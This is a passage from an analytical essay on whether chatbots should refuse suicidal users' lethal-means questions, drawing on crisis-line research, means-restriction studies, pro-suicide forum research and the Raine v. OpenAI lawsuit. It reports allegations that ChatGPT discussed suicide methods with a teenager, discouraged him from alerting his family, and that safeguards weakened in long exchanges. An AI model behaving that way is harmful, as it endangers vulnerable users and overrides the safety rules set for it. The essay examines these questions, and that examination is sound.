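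There is less evidence of lasting benefit. The Swedish researchers also cite Westerlund and Krysinska, who doubt that one short session, even with a skilled volunteer, can reverse a suicidal process that has developed over years. Crisis lines often try to refer people to longer-term care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, describes one in which 44% of suicidal or otherwise distressed callers whom an American line had referred to mental health care used it. Callers with health insurance and those already in treatment were more likely to do so. A user whom a chatbot sends to a crisis line may therefore be referred again, and is less likely to follow that second referral if they are not already in care.

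LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, interviewed 39 people aged 18 to 25 in Oregon who had experienced suicidal thoughts, some of whom had used crisis text services. They liked the privacy of texting and being able to think about and edit a message before sending it. Anonymity also attracted them, though a counsellor could break it. They found many of the conversations too generic. Some reported a clear benefit from the services, while others reported no effect or one that varied over time.

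These are much the same things that people like and dislike about chatbots. A young person who leaves a chatbot because of its stock phrases may meet more of them from a tired volunteer. The difference is that the volunteer, unlike a chatbot giving out the crisis service's number, can send help in an emergency. According to LaForge and colleagues, fewer than 1% of conversations with Crisis Text Line lead to a response from the police or emergency services, which should reassure most of the people who are afraid to text.

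Many people do not use helplines as a route to other help. Users in the Swedish chats returned to the helpline while also seeing psychologists and psychiatrists, or used it in place of professionals who had let them down. The researchers argue that helplines are wrong to see themselves as a first step towards care. Someone who has called a helpline many times before opening a chatbot already has the number.

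### A bridge to other people

Ajmani and colleagues think that a chatbot should connect users with other people, and that a referral alone fails because users are not yet ready to act on it. They draw on a theory of behaviour change in which a person first contemplates acting, then prepares, then acts. In their view, someone who opens a chatbot in a crisis has already admitted to needing help, and the chatbot should help them prepare. It might ask who in their life could be supportive, help them work out what to say, find a local service or rehearse a difficult conversation. It should also try to reduce any intention to act on suicidal thoughts.

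Ajmani and colleagues report that 60% of their respondents took a positive step of a kind known to help in a crisis after talking to a chatbot, which gives the idea some support. This includes 22% who tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, such as a breathing exercise. The 38% who turned to other people are more relevant to the bridge idea, with 20% seeking professional care and 18% talking to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had kept them going until they could ring their therapist in the morning.

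Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of these people would have called a friend or a therapist anyway. They were also describing the conversation they remembered best, and few had been actively suicidal at the time. Reaching out may have been much easier for the others than it would be for someone who is actively suicidal.

Their reasons for choosing a chatbot also show how difficult it might be to move them from the chatbot to human help. Some feared being judged, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. Some had fallen out with the person they would normally have told. One person's only support was a boyfriend, who was also the source of the problem. Another was distressed about being LGBTQ+ and had not come out to family or friends, who were likely to be hostile. Asking this person to name someone supportive might only confirm that there was nobody, so the chatbot would need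 to be able to suggest a service or a group instead.

Ajmani and colleagues see two risks in their own proposal. A chatbot that helps people prepare to talk to a person has to learn much more about them than one that refuses at once. If this information leaked, it could damage their job prospects or access to benefits, or expose them to prosecution in countries that treat suicidal behaviour as a crime. Users may also keep returning to the chatbot instead of going on to a person.

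### When disclosure continues and nobody else hears it

Premise 3 matters only if continued disclosure protects people, and Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT show that it may not. NPR, which has read the conversations, reports that they ran to almost 1,800 pages. Most of her requests were ordinary, such as for recipes, help with job applications and names for a puppy. She also used ChatGPT as a therapist, asking about her sleep, her medication and how to recover.

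She had people she could tell. She had moved in with her parents in the autumn of 2024, and her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. He helped her find a therapist, and both parents put her in touch with doctors. On slow mornings her parents would go into her room and find she had been on her phone for some time, but it did not occur to her mother that she was spending hours talking to a chatbot. Her best friend found the conversations months after her death.

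Disclosure may bring relief, and it lets somebody else act. Rottenberg may have got some relief from telling ChatGPT, but no other person knew, so nobody could act. ChatGPT had no way to check whether she followed up its referrals, and NPR could not establish whether she contacted 988. Her mother, Reiley, says Rottenberg was unable to act on much of ChatGPT's advice. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them care.

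Reiley believes Sophie would have opened up to people if she had not had the chatbot, but research on concealment suggests she might have told nobody. People hid suicidal thoughts from therapists and relatives long before chatbots existed, and more than a decade ago the Swedish helpline's users were telling anonymous volunteers what they kept from their doctors. Sophie's conversations cannot show which is right, and neither can the finding that 38% of Ajmani's respondents went on to contact another person, since they might have done so without a chatbot.

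The case also does not show that a hard refusal would have been safer. If Reiley is right, a refusal might have led her daughter to say more at home. But if Sophie was determined to hide her thoughts from the people close to her, a refusal would have ended the only conversation in which she was honest. Either way, the chatbot had months to ask her why it was so hard to tell her parents, and to help her find a way to do it.

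## The protective reasons for refusing lethal-means questions

The case for refusing is strongest when someone who has decided to die asks a chatbot how. Defenders of refusal need to show only that some people in this position will live because the chatbot withheld lethal-means information, even if refusing doesn't make them feel better or lead them to call a crisis line. Researchers could not ethically test this by giving the information to some people and withholding it from others, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from research on suicidal crises and means restriction.

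### A crisis may pass

Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself, describes a crisis as an altered state. In an interview for *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), she said that attention narrows to a single way out of the pain, while hope and memories of having coped before are hard to reach. People in this state do not realise that their feelings will probably be less intense in a few days, or even a few hours.

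Survivors often report that they acted quickly. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients soon after an attempt. Nearly half said they made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide on that occasion. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 people described their decision as sudden, made without settling their doubts. One said the doubts were "not resolved, just … silenced". Participants in *Correlates of Process of Suicide Attempt and Perception of Its Prevention* also tended to report little preparation and a short interval between decision and attempt.

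Only a third of people who consider suicide go on to attempt it, according to *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts*, and even they may have reasons for staying alive. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed studies of people who had come to hospital after harming themselves, and found that between 0.5% and 2% died by suicide within a year and more than 5% within about nine years. These rates are far above the general population's, but they contradict the belief that someone who survives one crisis will inevitably die in another. They do not show how many lives delaying an attempt would save, because some of these people had not meant to die, and those who survive may have been less determined than those who do not.

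According to *Suicide in Italy*, suicide is rarely sudden and usually follows a long process in which pain and despair build up. Accounts of suicide as a sudden act partly describe something different, since a person can think about suicide for years and still decide in minutes. The start of a crisis is also difficult to date. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* (Otsuka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015) could establish when suicidal thoughts had begun for only 2,274 of 2,818 people treated in Japanese emergency departments after an attempt. Studies of survivors also leave out the people who died, who may have planned for longer.

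Someone who acts within ten minutes of first thinking about suicide probably uses whatever is at hand and does no research. A person who asks a chatbot about lethal means is likely to be in a slower process, so a short delay may do little for them. Defenders of refusal can answer that someone may think about suicide for months but be in acute danger for only a few hours of that time. Whatever they learn while calm, they will still know during those hours, when they might be in no state to work it out for themselves. This argument is better than the one about delay because it applies whether or not the person is in crisis when they ask.

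*When to quit*, a paper on suicide attempts in depression, describes how waiting leaves time for distress to ease or for someone to step in, but can feel harder to bear the longer the distress lasts. A chatbot that withholds information and then goes quiet leaves the person to wait alone. The shortness of crises is therefore a good reason to keep the person company as well as to withhold lethal-means information.

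### From physical means to information

Means restriction has some of the best evidence of any approach to suicide prevention. Governments and others have taken dangerous products off sale, redesigned them or put up barriers to their use. *Means Restriction for Suicide Prevention* (Yip, Caine and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the research and concluded that many people do not look for another method when one is restricted. Those who do switch tend to use something less lethal, so fewer of them die.

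Studies have found that restricting access to one means of suicide saved lives even when other means were available. This makes sense if suicidal people are ambivalent. Someone whose chosen plan is blocked has to start again, and may reconsider or meet someone who notices that they are at risk. The finding weakens the common argument that refusing is pointless because the information is available elsewhere.

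But information differs from physical means. A barrier stops everyone who comes to it, and getting round it may require travel or waiting. A chatbot's refusal closes only one of many sources, and the user may find another within seconds by opening a new tab. A second difference supports refusing, because a chatbot can't take back information it has given, whereas someone can remove a dangerous object from a house.

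The closest evidence on the effect of information comes from studies of news reporting. *Association Between Suicide Reporting in the Media and Suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's death by suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. The World Health Organization accordingly asks journalists, in its guide *Preventing Suicide* (2023), not to describe the method and to tell readers where to find help.

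These results suggest that describing a method can lead to deaths, even when readers could have found the same facts elsewhere. They do not show that a chatbot's answer has the same effect. A news story reaches many people who were not looking for it, and it may influence them because they identify with the celebrity rather than because they learn anything practical. Someone who asks a chatbot about a method is already looking, so the answer may change their mind less than a news story would, but they may be more likely to use it.

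A refusal can be worth making even if most people get round it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 people at risk, and 90 of them find the same information elsewhere and act as they would have anyway. The value of the refusal then depends on the other ten. If eight give up the search and two find a source more harmful than the chatbot would have been, the refusal has probably prevented deaths. If those numbers are reversed, it has probably caused some. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the objection that people can find the information anyway applies only to the 90.

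### What a chatbot adds to a search result

Unlike a web page, a chatbot can fit its answer to the user's age, home and circumstances, and keep answering until nothing is unclear. This could undo part of what makes means restriction work. Many people who look for lethal-means information presumably stop because what they find is confusing, contradictory or does not apply to them. A chatbot is good at removing these obstacles, which give people time to think again.

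Whiteside says that people in crisis find it hard to solve problems, although small practical details about a method can feel urgent to them. Someone in that state might fail to make a plan alone, and a chatbot that answered follow-up questions would provide the problem-solving ability they had temporarily lost.

The user may also trust the chatbot more than a stranger's web page, particularly if he has used it for months to help with his work and talk about his troubles. If its other answers have been right, he may assume that its answer about lethal means is right too. Whiteside points out that chatbots can come to feel like real relationships, and that companies design them to be agreeable.

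This is plausible, but it is inferred from how chatbots work, and nobody has measured how much more dangerous a chatbot's answer is than a search result. Tailoring can also protect people. For example, ChatGPT's reply to the software engineer's suicide note used what she had told it before, which no web page could have done. A critic of refusal could fairly conclude that the risk lies in what the chatbot helps the user do, and that a personal reply is no more dangerous than an impersonal one if it contains nothing about means.

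The argument is also stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A general statement that some methods are more lethal than others tells a person much less than an answer about his own plan. The clinicians in McBain and colleagues' study drew a similar distinction when they rated questions by risk, but the chatbots were asked each question separately. A real user could ask several in a row, and the answers together might give him information the chatbot would have refused to provide all at once.

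### Not knowing who is asking

A toxicologist, a novelist, a worried mother and a man who intends to die can all type the same question. The chatbot has only their words to go on, and the man can say that he is a novelist. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to treat them alike. Defenders of refusal think it should then refuse them all, even if 99 of every 100 people who ask are safe. They argue that an answer may lead to the man's death, while a toxicologist who is refused loses some time but can consult textbooks and colleagues.

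Refusal is harder to justify when a worried mother asks. If her son is suicidal, she may want to know what to lock away, a form of means restriction, and refusing her could leave something dangerous within his reach. But she doesn't need to know how anyone would use it. A chatbot could tell her how to make her home safer without giving a suicidal man anything he could act on. Its answer can therefore depend on what the information is for, even when it doesn't know who she is.

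Uncertainty about the user is also a reason to do more than give a stock refusal. If the chatbot cannot rule out that the supposed novelist is in danger, it has a reason to ask him how he is, because a refusal alone would leave him in the same danger.

A company can apply stricter rules to children only if it knows which users are children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, partly on the ground that it had not taken proper steps to find this out. The states also allege that the company presented its app as suitable for users aged 12 or 13 and over to create an impression of safety. A limit that applies to all users also covers the children a company fails to identify, who would otherwise get the answers it meant for adults.

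The alternative is to make everyone prove their age. But people often confide in chatbots because nobody knows who they are, so an identity check could drive away some adults and teenagers. Checking ages also requires companies to collect more information about children. The day before the states filed their suits, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data.

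### An answer as approval

People who are unsure whether to live may look for signs of what others think they should do. If a friendly chatbot calmly answers a question about lethal means, a user could take this to mean that their plan is reasonable, even if the answer includes kind words. Frances says the most dangerous thing chatbots do is validate suicidal thoughts and recommend methods. Whiteside wants hard stops to prevent chatbots from encouraging harm or using language that romanticises suicide.

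On this argument, a refusal can help protect a suicidal person by showing that someone cares about them. A friend who says "I won't help you with that, because I don't want you to die" expresses care in a way that a search engine returning no results does not. A stock phrase about being unable to help conveys much less, and the interviews with refused users showed that some hear it as rejection. The wording of a refusal therefore affects whether it protects anyone in this way.

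Helping a suicidal man plan his death might endorse the idea, though no experiment has tested how suicidal users interpret an answer compared with a refusal. This concern does not apply to all talk about suicide, since prevention programmes teach volunteers to ask about it directly, and asking a man whether he is thinking of ending his life does not endorse the idea.

### Where specialists want the limit

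Whiteside calls reducing access to a person's preferred method one of the most effective forms of suicide prevention, and says that chatbots "must block that path, every time". She was also part of a coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts that wrote to OpenAI and other companies to ask for stronger safeguards. She says the coalition stressed in the letter that most suicidal crises are brief. It asked for special protections for young people. It also wanted chatbots to state that they are machines whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts, and to keep directing that person to trusted people and crisis lines. The coalition welcomed some of OpenAI's changes, including parental controls and age prediction, but thought them far from sufficient.

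She wants the chatbot to stay involved. In her model, it would first judge whether someone plans to act that day or has thoughts that come and go. It would offer a person in acute crisis help with getting through "the next 10 minutes", a connection to 988, and some steps to reduce stress while they are on the line. If someone wanted it to act as a therapist, it would say that it is a machine and suggest working out who in their life they could talk to. She calls this acting as a bridge, the same word Ajmani and colleagues use.

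Whiteside wants the chatbot to say every time that it is a machine and that human connection matters, which conflicts with what users have reported. Anna, who had already tried a crisis line, found this kind of repetition unhelpful. Whiteside might accept some irritation in order to prevent dependence, and the people she is thinking of may be at higher risk than Anna was. But neither she nor the coalition cites a test of how often a chatbot can repeat this before people stop listening.

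### What Adam Raine's parents allege

The most prominent lawsuit about these questions is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, expanded the case in the *First Amended Complaint*, and the rest of this part gives their account.

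In late 2024 Adam told ChatGPT that he felt no happiness and, later, that knowing he could end his life calmed him. ChatGPT answered with sympathy and open questions but did not suggest professional help. From January 2025 it discussed methods with him in detail, and it continued after he showed it evidence of an attempt. On the night he died, it gave him technical advice about his plan.

The family also alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from people who might have helped. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him he chose to show. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, it urged him not to. If this is accurate, he was still ambivalent and looking for a way to be stopped, and the chatbot advised against a step that might have saved him.

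According to the family's account in Fortune (2025), ChatGPT sometimes offered Adam crisis resources but often did not. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Those flags suggest that the company's software had detected the danger, at least in individual messages, while the conversations continued.

### Three versions of OpenAI's rules

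The family argues that OpenAI chose to weaken its safeguards. The plaintiffs' press summary, *News Alert* (2025), describes this as a change in their legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. As evidence, they cite two changes to the wording of OpenAI's published rules.

| Rules | What the text required | How the family reads it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Answer requests for inappropriate content, including self-harm content, with a refusal such as "I can't answer that" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
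| May 2024 Model Spec | Let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and "not change or quit the conversation", without encouraging or enabling self-harm | Keeping the user engaged came first, and the instructions contradicted each other |
| February 2025 Model Spec | Take extra care in risky situations and try to prevent imminent harm, without encouraging or enabling self-harm | Suicide was no longer on the list of prohibited content |

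The 2022 rule was probably narrower than the family claims. It defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A request for a story glorifying suicide would fit that definition, but it is much less clear that a teenager saying he wants to die would. So the guidelines may never have required ChatGPT to turn away someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts, though a model trained on them might have done so.

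Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that the 2024 rules were contradictory because they required ChatGPT to keep the conversation going but not enable self-harm. In principle, ChatGPT could do both, just as a person can stay with a friend all night while refusing to help him die. The family's complaint about another pair of instructions is stronger. The rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also, the family says, to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify what they meant. A chatbot that isn't allowed to ask has little chance of distinguishing a novelist from a boy in danger.

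The February 2025 change also cannot have started the discussions of methods, which by the family's account began in January. The *News Alert* reports that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The family attributes this growth to the new rules. But his condition was getting worse over the same months, and we can't tell from one person's figures how much the rules contributed.

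If the allegations are true, ChatGPT broke the rules in force at the time, since every version prohibited encouraging self-harm and the later two also prohibited enabling it. The more serious question is why the model did not follow them. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-message tests, but only 73.5% of the time in tests with several turns. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. But the results are consistent with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, and Adam's were very long.

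### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death devastating but said a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). The company says he told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". It also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life and they had not responded.

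OpenAI also argues that Adam misused the product, because its terms prohibit users from seeking advice on self-harm, and that the family quotes selectively from the chats. It submitted the logs to the court under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's selection (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Edelson called the response disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act. Whatever its legal merits, the misuse defence is weak as an account of safety, because a company that expects some suicidal people to ask for lethal-means information cannot rely on them to obey its terms of use.

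In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits over deaths and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's 2026 order on coordination lists *Raine* among the cases. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are now suing both OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This was an early step, and no jury had yet heard the allegations. Bernard and Hendrix report that four more private suits filed in October are likely to join.

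### More than 100 referrals

Both critics and defenders of refusal can cite *Raine*. The family blames OpenAI for refusing too little. It wants mandatory age verification, parental controls and the automatic ending of any conversation about suicide or self-harm methods, among other changes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). If the family's account is right, Adam received tailored answers from a chatbot he trusted during a crisis, when he still wanted someone to stop him. Nearly every protective reason for refusing applies to his case, and declining to discuss methods would have removed the most dangerous part of the conversations.

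If OpenAI's defence is also right, ChatGPT suggested help more than 100 times and Adam still died, which weakens the case for relying on referrals. The two accounts are compatible, because a chatbot can refer a user to help in one message and discuss methods in the next. The count includes suggestions to talk to trusted people as well as to contact crisis services, and it does not show whether ChatGPT ever asked Adam what had happened when he sought help. If he believed that the people around him had not responded, being told again to speak to them may have meant little.

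Neither account shows what a hard refusal would have done. He might have told his brother, looked elsewhere or said nothing to anyone. The family's lawyers ask for more than a refusal. They argue that a reasonable system would have detected the emergency from the accumulated messages, suggested help, alerted the appropriate authorities and only then ended the discussion. An alert would have brought in another person, whereas a crisis-line number does so only if the user calls it. But being reported is also what many people who hide suicidal thoughts fear most.

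The best argument for automatically ending such conversations is that a model may be unable to follow its own rules in a long one. If it declines to give lethal-means information only about three-quarters of the time in longer exchanges, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's tests, a person who keeps asking will probably get an answer. Ending the conversation may then be safer, even for a user who has nobody else to talk to. The argument weakens as models become better at declining over hundreds of messages, so whether it applies to a given model should be tested in conversations as long as Adam's.

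## Whether refused users turn to worse sources

A user whose chatbot refuses can open another tab within seconds. Critics of refusal say that some users go elsewhere because of it (premise 4) and that what they find there is worse (premise 5). If both premises are true, refusing could send people towards the information it is meant to keep from them. Most of the evidence is indirect, and much of it predates today's chatbots.

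### Going because of the refusal, or going anyway

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for lethal-means information, gets a refusal and is reading a pro-suicide forum an hour later. The refusal may have sent him there, but he may also have had the forum open all evening, or have planned to check the chatbot's answer against what people there say. The refusal sent him there only if he would have stayed away had the chatbot answered, and nobody can observe what he would have done.

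Researchers could estimate displacement for groups of people. As an invented example, suppose 30 of every 100 refused users visit a forum within a month, compared with 20 of every 100 similar users who got an answer. The refusals would then account for about 10 of the 30 visitors. No ethics committee would approve a trial that gave people the answer, but companies often change how their models respond, so researchers could use volunteers' browsing records to check whether forum visits rose when a popular chatbot began refusing more.

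People in a worsening crisis may start looking for information on lethal means even if no chatbot has refused them. *Online help for people with suicidal thoughts* (Biddle, Derges and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews conducted between 2014 and 2016 with 53 adults who had used the internet in connection with suicidal feelings. Most had attempted suicide. When their feelings were acute, most had avoided or ignored pages offering help, because they had made up their minds or thought it was too late. One had begun by looking for information and support, then searched for methods just before an attempt and skipped the links to help because "this isn't what I'm looking for". If a chatbot had refused this person just before that search, the search would have happened anyway.

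Biddle and colleagues also cite a survey in which 45% of young people with suicidal thoughts, and 70% of those who had attempted suicide, had used the internet for reasons related to suicide. Those reasons include looking for help, so the figures don't measure visits to pro-suicide forums. But the survey shows that many people at risk were already searching online before they could ask a chatbot, so treating every forum visit after a refusal as caused by the refusal would exaggerate the problem.

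The same interviews also give critics of refusal some support. Most participants complained that help sites mainly directed them to other services, such as a doctor or a phone line. Many already knew about these services, and some had gone online because the services had not helped. One said that being sent back to the same places makes you think "maybe this can't be helped". A referral-only reply from a chatbot could give someone like this a reason to keep looking, though an interview study cannot show how many people do so or where they go.

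*Raine v. OpenAI* is little help with premise 4, because Adam Raine's parents allege that the chatbot answered him. In other cases, an inquest might find from browsing history that someone visited a forum a minute after a chatbot refused them, but the coroner would still have to judge whether the person would have gone there anyway.

### Four places to go

A refused user's easiest option is to ask the same chatbot again in different words. Chatbots can change course quickly when a user pushes back, as many did in the September audit by Nepal and colleagues after the user declined a referral, so someone who wants to talk may get a better conversation by persisting. Persisting is more dangerous for someone who wants lethal-means information, because safeguards can weaken over a long exchange. He may also learn to hide why he is asking. Any answer he then gets may be no more detailed than an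 answer to his first question would have been, but the chatbot will have less reason to ask how he is.

A refused user can also switch to another mainstream chatbot. In the interviews by Tang and colleagues, the only direct evidence that refusals send users elsewhere is one such switch, which had nothing to do with suicide. U6 says she moved to Gemini because ChatGPT kept steering her away from questions about religious practice. Gemini could not go as deep as she wanted, but "at least it could guide me somehow", and by her account she ended up better off.

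Someone who made the same switch after a refusal about suicide could well be refused again, because some Gemini models have been more cautious than ChatGPT in audits. A second refusal might discourage them, but it would not expose them to lethal-means information, so premise 4 would be true of them and premise 5 false.

An unrestricted model has no working safeguards, so it might answer in detail, adapt the answer to the user and never mention help. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and, with some skill, alter, are often confused with unrestricted ones, but they become unrestricted only if their maker leaves out the safety training or somebody removes or bypasses it. The open-weight models that Nepal and colleagues tested did refer users to help. They typically stopped doing so after fewer declined referrals than the companies' flagship models (a median of 0.47 against 2.61),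 but there was no statistically significant difference between the types of model.

It is unclear how many suicidal people use unrestricted models. Even a dangerous model supports premise 5 only if it is worse than the mainstream chatbot would have been had that chatbot answered. If both would give the same information, the unrestricted model is worse only for other reasons, such as encouraging the user or having no other program monitor the conversation for signs of danger.

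The fourth possibility is a pro-suicide forum, which, unlike the others, has people on it. They may encourage someone to die, but they may also be the first people that person has spoken to honestly in months.

### Why people join pro-suicide forums

Forum members' explanations lend premise 4 some support. For Vice's *People are dying after joining a pro choice suicide forum*, the journalist Shayla Love reviewed hundreds of posts on one suicide forum. She concluded that people end up there because they feel too heavily censored on other forums. One member liked being able to discuss suicide without "platitudes" or "guilt-tripping", but had come mainly for the open discussion of methods. Another claimed to have found more genuine support and empathy there than from anyone else, including doctors and therapists.

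These members wanted either to be heard or to learn methods, and a chatbot could safely meet only the first need. Talking openly about suicide, without platitudes, might keep some people from turning to a forum to be heard. But a chatbot would have to provide methods to satisfy someone who came only for those. The complaint about censorship therefore supports continuing to talk with suicidal users, but it is a much weaker argument for answering their questions about lethal means.

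Other research also suggests that company matters to people who use such sites. *Understanding Self-Harm and Suicide Websites* interviewed ten users by email, who described the sites as sources of empathy, communities and a way of coping with distress. The researchers recruited them on the sites, so the sample excluded people who had tried one and left in disgust.

People also find forums without being refused first. Several members of the site in Vice's article had learned of it from an earlier Vice article, published in 2015. Hugo Metcalfe, an independent researcher, came across several forums while studying young people's conversations about mental health. In *Talking about suicide online*, a letter to The Psychologist, Metcalfe (2019) described them as a few clicks from Google's home page.

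The members' accounts are also limited because they explain why people left other forums, not chatbots. A moderator who deletes a post silences someone in front of a community they may have belonged to for years, whereas a chatbot refuses in private, which may be less humiliating or may be lonelier. To learn whether refusals have a similar effect, researchers would need to ask people who recently joined a forum whether a chatbot had refused them, and what they would have done if it hadn't.

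### What people find there

Pro-suicide forums are probably worse than a refusal for most people at risk. In *Representing suicide* (2021), Marsh, Winter and Marzano analysed 55 threads on a forum whose members call themselves "pro-choice". When someone announced a plan to die, other members usually expressed sympathy, hoped the person would find peace and wished them luck. Members also shared information about methods. When they objected to a plan, they tended to urge another method. Such advice could undo much of the benefit of means restriction, which depends partly on people not switching methods.

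The researchers chose these threads because they discussed a particular method, so other discussions on the forum may have gone differently. They also read 199 posts on Reddit, where moderators could remove talk of methods. When people there disclosed suicidal thoughts, others often asked what was wrong, offered to listen and tried to give them hope. A refused user who wants human company can therefore find it without joining a pro-suicide forum.

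Forums may also discourage people from telling anyone else. According to Metcalfe, one of the more common posts advised members not to mention their suicidal thoughts to outsiders, in case they ended up "locked up in a mental hospital". Many people already hide their thoughts for this reason, and on a forum they would find others who agree with them. A chatbot that repeats a referral may be irritating, but it at least directs users to someone who could help.

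Forum members dispute this picture. In posts or to researchers, including Marsh and colleagues, they have said that they help one another recover and seek help, that their problems come from their lives outside the forum, and that having somewhere to talk can itself prevent suicide. Marsh and colleagues take these claims seriously, partly because they question whether researchers should assume that the goal is prevention.

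Some evidence from other kinds of online community supports the members' last claim. *Lived experience peer support programs for suicide prevention*, a review of support from people who have been suicidal themselves, describes a survey of message-board users by Kral and Eichenberg. In the survey, 31% said that taking part had made their suicidal thoughts less intense, and 22% felt more motivated to seek professional help, but using the boards did not increase help-seeking elsewhere. A systematic review by Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2017) of research on the relationship between young people's internet use and self-harm and suicide found 14 articles about forums. Nine reported good effects, though these came from only five independent studies, and the other five articles reported both good and bad effects. Most of the 14 were of low or medium quality.

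These results provide little evidence about pro-suicide forums. The systematic review covered dedicated support forums, one of which researchers had built. Surveys of current members also leave out anyone who has died. The results do show that contact with other people online can help, so a pro-suicide forum may offer valuable contact while also exposing users to lethal harm.

Some people use both pro-suicide and anti-suicide sites. Lamont-Mills, Briggs and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons*, surveyed 90 adults at elevated risk. Of the 26 who said what kinds of site they had used for such reasons, nine had used only anti-suicide sites, five only pro-suicide sites and 12 both. Most of those who had used a pro-suicide site, 12 of 17, had therefore also used an anti-suicide one. People who went online for these reasons were at higher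 risk overall than those who did not, but were also more likely to tell others about their suicidal thoughts.

The researchers also found no difference between the two groups in how likely people thought they were to attempt suicide in future. They tentatively suggest that going online may lower this likelihood, but that is a generous reading because the survey was small enough to miss a real difference and asked everyone only once. The survey is evidence that visiting a forum does not necessarily end all contact with help, but it cannot show that the visit was safe.

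The reported deaths are the most serious evidence against the forums. KVPR (2022), a public radio station, interviewed the New York Times journalist Megan Twohey, who had confirmed 45 deaths among participants in a forum with tens of thousands of members. In an opinion column, Stock (2025) wrote that the British regulator Ofcom was investigating a forum with more than 40,000 members, which officials had linked to 50 deaths in the UK. Dividing the 50 deaths by the membership would not give a usable death rate, because the count covers only UK deaths, while some members may live elsewhere, and nobody knows how many deaths have gone unnoticed.

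Even an accurate death rate would not show how many deaths a forum caused, since its members were at high risk before they joined. Two mothers told Vice they were certain their children would still be alive if they had never found the site. April Foreman, a psychologist on the board of the American Association of Suicidology, told Vice that closing the site would make no appreciable difference to the number of suicides. Both views could be right, because a forum could cause some deaths without visibly changing a national total of more than 47,000 suicides a year.

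### What happened after communities were banned

Critics sometimes cite the history of one well-known forum as a warning, because it reportedly grew out of a community that Reddit had banned. In March 2018 Reddit banned one of the most popular pro-suicide boards. Metcalfe reports that the board's users felt silenced and had lost a place to share their feelings without fear of judgement, and that numerous other sites then appeared for them. According to KVPR, the forum, which Twohey investigated, opened in the same month, so the reported link to Reddit is plausible. It also fits a longer pattern. Marsh and colleagues trace such groups back to an unmoderated newsgroup in 1990, whose successors have repeatedly faced calls for closure and found new places to meet.

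But the dates do not show how many of the forum's members came from the banned board. The ban may also have affected someone who joined in 2021 without ever having used the board, if it led somebody to build a forum that would not otherwise have existed. Refusals by mainstream chatbots could similarly create demand for unrestricted ones, which people who were never refused might then use. A study of only refused users would miss any harm to those people.

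Research on other banned communities gives some idea of how many people follow when a group moves. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. One supported Donald Trump and the other was for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

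| | Trump supporters | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting on Reddit before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting on the new site after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Usernames found on both | 8,651 | 286 |
| Estimated change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |

Even if everyone posting on the new sites had come from Reddit, they would have made up less than half of the original community in one case and about an eighth in the other. Matching usernames gives only 11% and 2%, but these figures are too low because many people chose new names. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers than before.

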